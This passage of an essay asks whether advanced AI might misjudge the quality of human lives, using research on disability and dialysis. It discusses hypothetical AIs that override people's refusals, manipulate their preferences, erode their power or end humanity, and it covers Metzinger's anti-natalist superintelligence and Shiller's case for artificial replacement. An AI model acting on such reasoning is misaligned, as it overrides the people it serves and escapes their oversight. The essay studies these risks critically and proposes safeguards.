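| Attention to what humanity has lost | Partly. Better forecasts of how people adapt would help, but the AI could still weigh the loss heavily |
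| A standard that prizes achievement and control | No, because the disagreement is about what makes a life good |

### What asking and measuring would fix

A capable AI could ask billions of people about their lives instead of imagining them, sample their moods during the day as the dialysis researchers did, and read the research on how outsiders misjudge other people's lives. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes a roughly similar design, in which machines learn to predict which life each person would prefer but treat the predictions as "highly uncertain and incomplete". Each person could have a separate model, so a man who uses a wheelchair and likes his life needn't have it judged by what the average person would choose.

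This seems a good answer where the error comes from ignorance or poor prediction. Healthy people greatly overestimated how much dialysis lowers mood, but an AI with measurements of patients' mood would have no reason to rely on their guess. People often set patients' reports aside in favour of what they imagine, but a far better forecaster presumably wouldn't.

An AI cannot learn from measurements alone how much those measurements matter. Two AIs could know how the cyclist who took up chess felt at every minute of her life and still disagree about whether she is as well off as before, if one is a hedonist and the other isn't. Some philosophers think a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover which theory of well-being is correct. Others, including Metzinger, think there are no moral facts to discover.

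Metzinger (2017), in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, imagines a superintelligence that knows far more than people do, shares their values and wants to help them. It discovers that conscious creatures suffer much more often than they can notice, because evolution has equipped them to deceive themselves. It also finds that people's own values make relieving suffering more urgent than adding joy. It concludes that future conscious beings would be better off never existing, and that people can't see this because of their "existence bias", a drive to go on living almost no matter what.

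Metzinger says that his scenario is not a prediction and that its premise about hidden suffering might be false. He notes that anti-natalists generally oppose having children and don't call for killing anyone. He also considers a happier version, in which the AI helps people change their brains so that their lives become worth living. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A reply to Thomas Metzinger’s BAAN thought experiment* also treats the scenario as a tool for thinking.

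Metzinger's superintelligence has people's reports about their own lives but discounts them. Reynolds and Timpe's *Disability and Social Epistemology* discusses how regularly others disregard disabled people's testimony, and in Metzinger's scenario the whole species is in that position. By appealing to existence bias, the superintelligence also explains away every objection in advance.

A claim of bias can be true even when it suits the person making it, so it needs testing. The dialysis study is a small test. The patients and the healthy people were both in a good mood on average, and the healthy people later remembered their week as worse than they had reported at the time. If people hid their suffering from themselves, one would expect the opposite. Ninety-eight people can't settle how human lives go in general, and Metzinger could reply that evolution distorts momentary reports too. But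 then no report could count against his premise, and an AI that reasoned this way could no longer learn from people how their lives were going.

### From a low estimate to action

A low estimate of people's well-being doesn't necessarily threaten them. A doctor who thinks her patient has a hard life may try harder to relieve his pain. An AI's low estimate would lead to something people don't want only if the AI had a goal that depended on their well-being, a level of well-being below which it would step in, the power to do so, and either the authority to override a refusal or nothing to stop it.

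A hypothetical example shows how underrating people's lives could change whose lives an AI intervenes in. Suppose people's true life satisfaction is normally distributed, with an average of 6 out of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and an AI intervenes in the life of anyone it rates below 4. If it rates everyone correctly, it intervenes only in the lives of people more than one standard deviation below average. If it rates everyone one point too low, it also intervenes in the lives of people whose true satisfaction is between 4 and 5.

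| The AI's readings | Share of people flagged | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 15.9% | None |
| One point too low | 30.9% | 15.0% of people flagged although they are above 4 |
| One point too high | 6.7% | 9.2% of people missed although they are below 4 |
| Four points too low | 84.1% | 68.3% of people flagged although they are above 4 |

If the AI rated lives one point too low, it would wrongly flag about 1.2 billion people in a population of eight billion. One point is half a standard deviation, which is smaller than the gap between healthy people's estimates and patients' ratings for lung disease, though much of that gap may not be error. The last row uses an error of two standard deviations, about as large as the gap for dialysis.

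The AI might instead pass a single judgment on humanity based on its average satisfaction. Underestimating satisfaction by one point would then make no difference, because the estimated average of 5 would still be above the threshold of 4. Underestimating it by more than two points would condemn everyone, including the 84.1% whose satisfaction is really above the threshold. Compared with judging people one by one, this approach reduces the harm from small errors but increases the harm from large ones.

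Whether it is worse to underrate or overrate people's lives also depends on what the AI does to those it flags. If it only offers them help, underrating is a nuisance, and overrating is worse because it leaves miserable people without help. If it alters their brains or stops them from having children, underrating is far worse.

Hinton's proposal for safe AI bears on whether an AI could override a refusal. He expects any smart AI agent to try to stay alive and gain more control. He therefore wants developers to give AI something like a mother's instincts, so that it protects people rather than controlling them (Fortune, 2025). He prefers mothers to assistants as a model because "you can't fire your mother" (TechCentral.ie, 2026). At a Toronto conference in spring 2026, he showed a slide that described the goal as an AI that wants people "to be happy and to realize their full but rather limited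 potential" (BetaKit, *Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our mother*).

A good mother rightly overrides her baby's refusals many times a day, because the baby knows nothing about stairs or vaccines. Disabled adults have good reason to object when others treat them this way. An AI that thought of adults as babies and also underrated their lives would have a motive and an excuse to override them. This is an inference, not Hinton's view. He was looking for a way to stop AI from wiping people out, and he called his proposal "the best I can do here, so far".

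Some arguments for replacing humanity with AI don't depend on misjudging anyone's life. Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* argues that human lives are "quite suboptimal" and that we may be able to create artificial beings whose lives are much better and use fewer resources. Shiller also holds that we should greatly improve the lives of future generations when doing so requires comparatively little sacrifice from us. He concludes that humanity should arrange its own extinction by having fewer children or none.

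Shiller considers an objection he associates with Barnes and Rosemarie Garland-Thomson, that imperfections give a life depth. He replies that designers could give artificial beings exactly the imperfections that do them good. He also thinks many of us are "numbed" to the tragedy of ageing because we are so used to it. This resembles the suspicion that disabled people have talked themselves into contentment, and similar evidence counts against it, since older people in one American survey reported being happier than younger people. But Shiller could accept that older people are happy and keep his conclusion. If artificial lives would be a 10, his argument still favors giving them the resources even if human lives are a 9. Correcting outsiders' error therefore doesn't protect people from his argument.

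However, Shiller rejects forcing replacement on living people and would allow small human communities to remain for the sake of diversity. He also says readers may treat the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions.

It is unclear how many people who build AI are comfortable with human extinction. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an opinion piece that opposes that view, reports the researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with it because AI would be morally superior, and another 5% because AI would be fitter to survive. These figures are his guesses, not survey results. The piece also criticises Shulman and Bostrom for discussing a compromise that gives 99.99% of resources to digital minds and 0.01% to humans. If AI made the economy 10,000 times larger, 0.01% of it would equal everything people have now. Whether people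 could live well on that share depends on whether they could rely on keeping it.

Several rules could stop an AI from acting on a low estimate:

- It could treat a competent adult's refusal as final. This would block forced treatment or brain alteration. It wouldn't block a slow withdrawal of land and energy, or a gradual decline in births, because no one person is ever asked to agree to those.
- It could keep estimates of well-being out of decisions about who survives, as American law partly does with QALYs.
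- It could have to ask before doing anything irreversible. Russell's proposal gives a machine a reason to ask, since it knows it may be wrong, but an AI that was confidently mistaken might not bother.

Another approach would avoid relying on an AI's opinion of people. The forum post *moral extension risk* suggests arranging local incentives so that people flourish whether or not anyone in charge judges them valuable. Its author thinks this requires people to remain useful, and therefore requires a ban on artificial general intelligence. Kulveit and colleagues' analysis supports the claim that people must remain useful, because they argue that people lose protection when institutions stop needing them.

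### When contentment hides a loss

An AI could also take the lesson of the disability paradox too far. It would believe people who said their lives were good and expect them to adapt to whatever happened next, so it would see every further loss of human power as harmless.

In the milder version of Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, people could easily report that their lives are good, since the economy grows and they may be better entertained than ever. Even in the harsher version, some pleasures could be abundant, including virtual worlds full of AI characters and drugs that make it easy to stay in pleasant moods. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in the harsher version to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence. They compare people in the milder version to the Indigenous peoples of North America, whose cultures are in some ways more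 vibrant than ever but marginal within modern states. The second comparison is more useful here because it shows that people can flourish while losing influence. An AI that looked only at the flourishing would miss that loss.

How serious this danger is depends on how completely people adapt. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that average life satisfaction starts at 6, that humanity gives up one more area of control every decade, and that each loss at first lowers satisfaction by half a point.

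| How much of each drop people recover | Average after ten losses |
|---|---|
| A third, roughly as severely disabled people did in one British analysis | 2.7 |
| Nine-tenths | 5.5 |
| All of it | 6 |

If people recovered only a third of each drop in satisfaction, the average would fall below 4 at the seventh loss, and an AI that intervened below 4 would notice. If they recovered nine-tenths, the AI would never see anything alarming. Over a century, most of the people who remembered each loss would die. Their grandchildren would never have had the lost power, and some small studies of people born with a disability found them about as satisfied as everyone else. So the average could plausibly recover fully over several generations, even if no individual did.

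Writers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want or ought to want, have noticed that people's preferences adapt to their circumstances. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) warns that an AI that followed people's preferences might act on data that reflects entrenched discrimination. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) asks what an AI should do for someone whose preferences have adapted to an oppressive or addictive environment, and adds that optimising for what people want now risks manipulating what they want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that if success means satisfying the preferences people express, a system that has shaped people's choices can score as well as one that respects them.

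An AI could put things out of people's reach and then ask them whether they minded, which nobody did to the fox in Aesop's fable of the grapes. It could also influence their answer without lying. Kulveit and colleagues note that culture shapes what people want, and AI systems might come to write most of the stories and lessons through which people learn what a good life is. People who depend on an AI for everything may also tell it that they are fine whether or not they are, as a locked-in patient might when his wife is writing down his answers.

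Some early evidence suggests that users' approval is a poor guide to whether an AI is doing them good. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, for those that might distort a user's beliefs or lead her to hand over her moral judgments or decisions that ought to reflect her values. Severe cases were rare, with the most common kind appearing in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated interactions, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a larger share of thumbs-up than average.

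The ratings also depended on whether users noticed the harm. Users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still gave above-average ratings. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on the AI's words or judgments in ways that went against their own values, partly because the researchers often identified these cases by the users' regret. Approval therefore seems least informative about harms that people don't recognise, which an overly trusting AI would miss.

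The study is limited because users choose which conversations to rate, nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply, and the software that classified the conversations makes mistakes. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that scores replies for use in training, and found that it neither strongly encouraged nor discouraged the harmful replies. The study therefore shows that thumbs-up ratings wouldn't reveal whether AI developers were training systems to make people content with less power, but not that developers are doing so.

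A humanity with very little power would also count as empowered under Sharma and colleagues' definition of disempowerment. They count a person as empowered in a situation if she sees it accurately and acts on her own values, and they say that even a prisoner can be empowered in this sense. The definition makes sense for judging a single conversation, and they distinguish the disempowerment it covers from the permanent, structural loss of power that Kulveit and colleagues describe. An AI that used the definition to judge a whole society could conclude that everyone was empowered even though nobody could change anything.

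An AI that discounted people's reports that they are content, to avoid this mistake, would be back in the same position as Metzinger's superintelligence. A partial solution is to separate whether people's lives are good from what anyone may take from them. A wheelchair user who no longer cares about the upper floor of her library is still owed a lift. Similarly, an AI could accept that people are happy and still have no right to reduce their power further or refuse to give it back. This rule would have to apply whether or not people agree, because an AI that shapes what people want can get them to agree.

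People could also test whether contentment hides a loss by restoring some of what they had given up. Ubel was content without his piano and delighted to have it back. If a town ran its own affairs for five years and then refused to hand them back to the AI, its earlier contentment would seem poor evidence that nothing had been missing. This is an inference from medical cases, which also give reason for caution. Former colostomy patients rated life with a colostomy much lower than current patients did, and it isn't clear which group was right. The townspeople might also exaggerate how bad their old life had been.

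### Where the comparison with disability fails

Disabled people live among people without their disability. Some of their losses come from being shut out of buildings and jobs designed for others, and some may come from comparing themselves with those others. If all of humanity were diminished, nobody would have undiminished neighbours to compare themselves with. But their surroundings might be designed for AI systems, and people would have to persuade those systems to accommodate them.

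It would also be much harder to find out who was right. By measuring dialysis patients and healthy people in the same week, researchers discovered that healthy people misjudge life on dialysis. In a diminished humanity there might be no undiminished group to measure, only surveys from before the loss. A person who rates her life a 7 in 2150 may mean something different from a person who gave the same rating in 2026. Patients' standards can shift within a single study, and nobody knows how far a whole culture's standards might shift in a century. Even an AI that wanted to be fair would face this problem, as would anyone trying to check its estimate.

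The losses also differ in kind. A paralysed man has lost an ability, whereas a woman in a diminished humanity might be as healthy and clever as her grandmother and lack only a reason for anyone to pay or consult her. The closest human experiences are probably unemployment, retirement and colonisation, and studies of those would be a better guide to her life than studies of spinal injury.

No one has studied judges who are far more capable than the people they judge. In the disability surveys, both sides were human, and some of the outsiders' pessimism came from imagining the condition happening to themselves. An AI might not do that. Humans judge the lives of less capable animals, but animals can't correct those judgments by answering a survey.

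The comparison may also put too much weight on what an AI thinks of human lives. As *moral extension risk* observes, human civilisations have historically not treated less developed ones very kindly. Conquerors generally took land because they wanted it, and a more accurate view of how happy its owners were would probably not have stopped them. Similarly, in Kulveit and colleagues' harsher scenario, AI systems compete with people for land, energy and raw materials, and people could lose these without any AI having judged whether human life is worth living.
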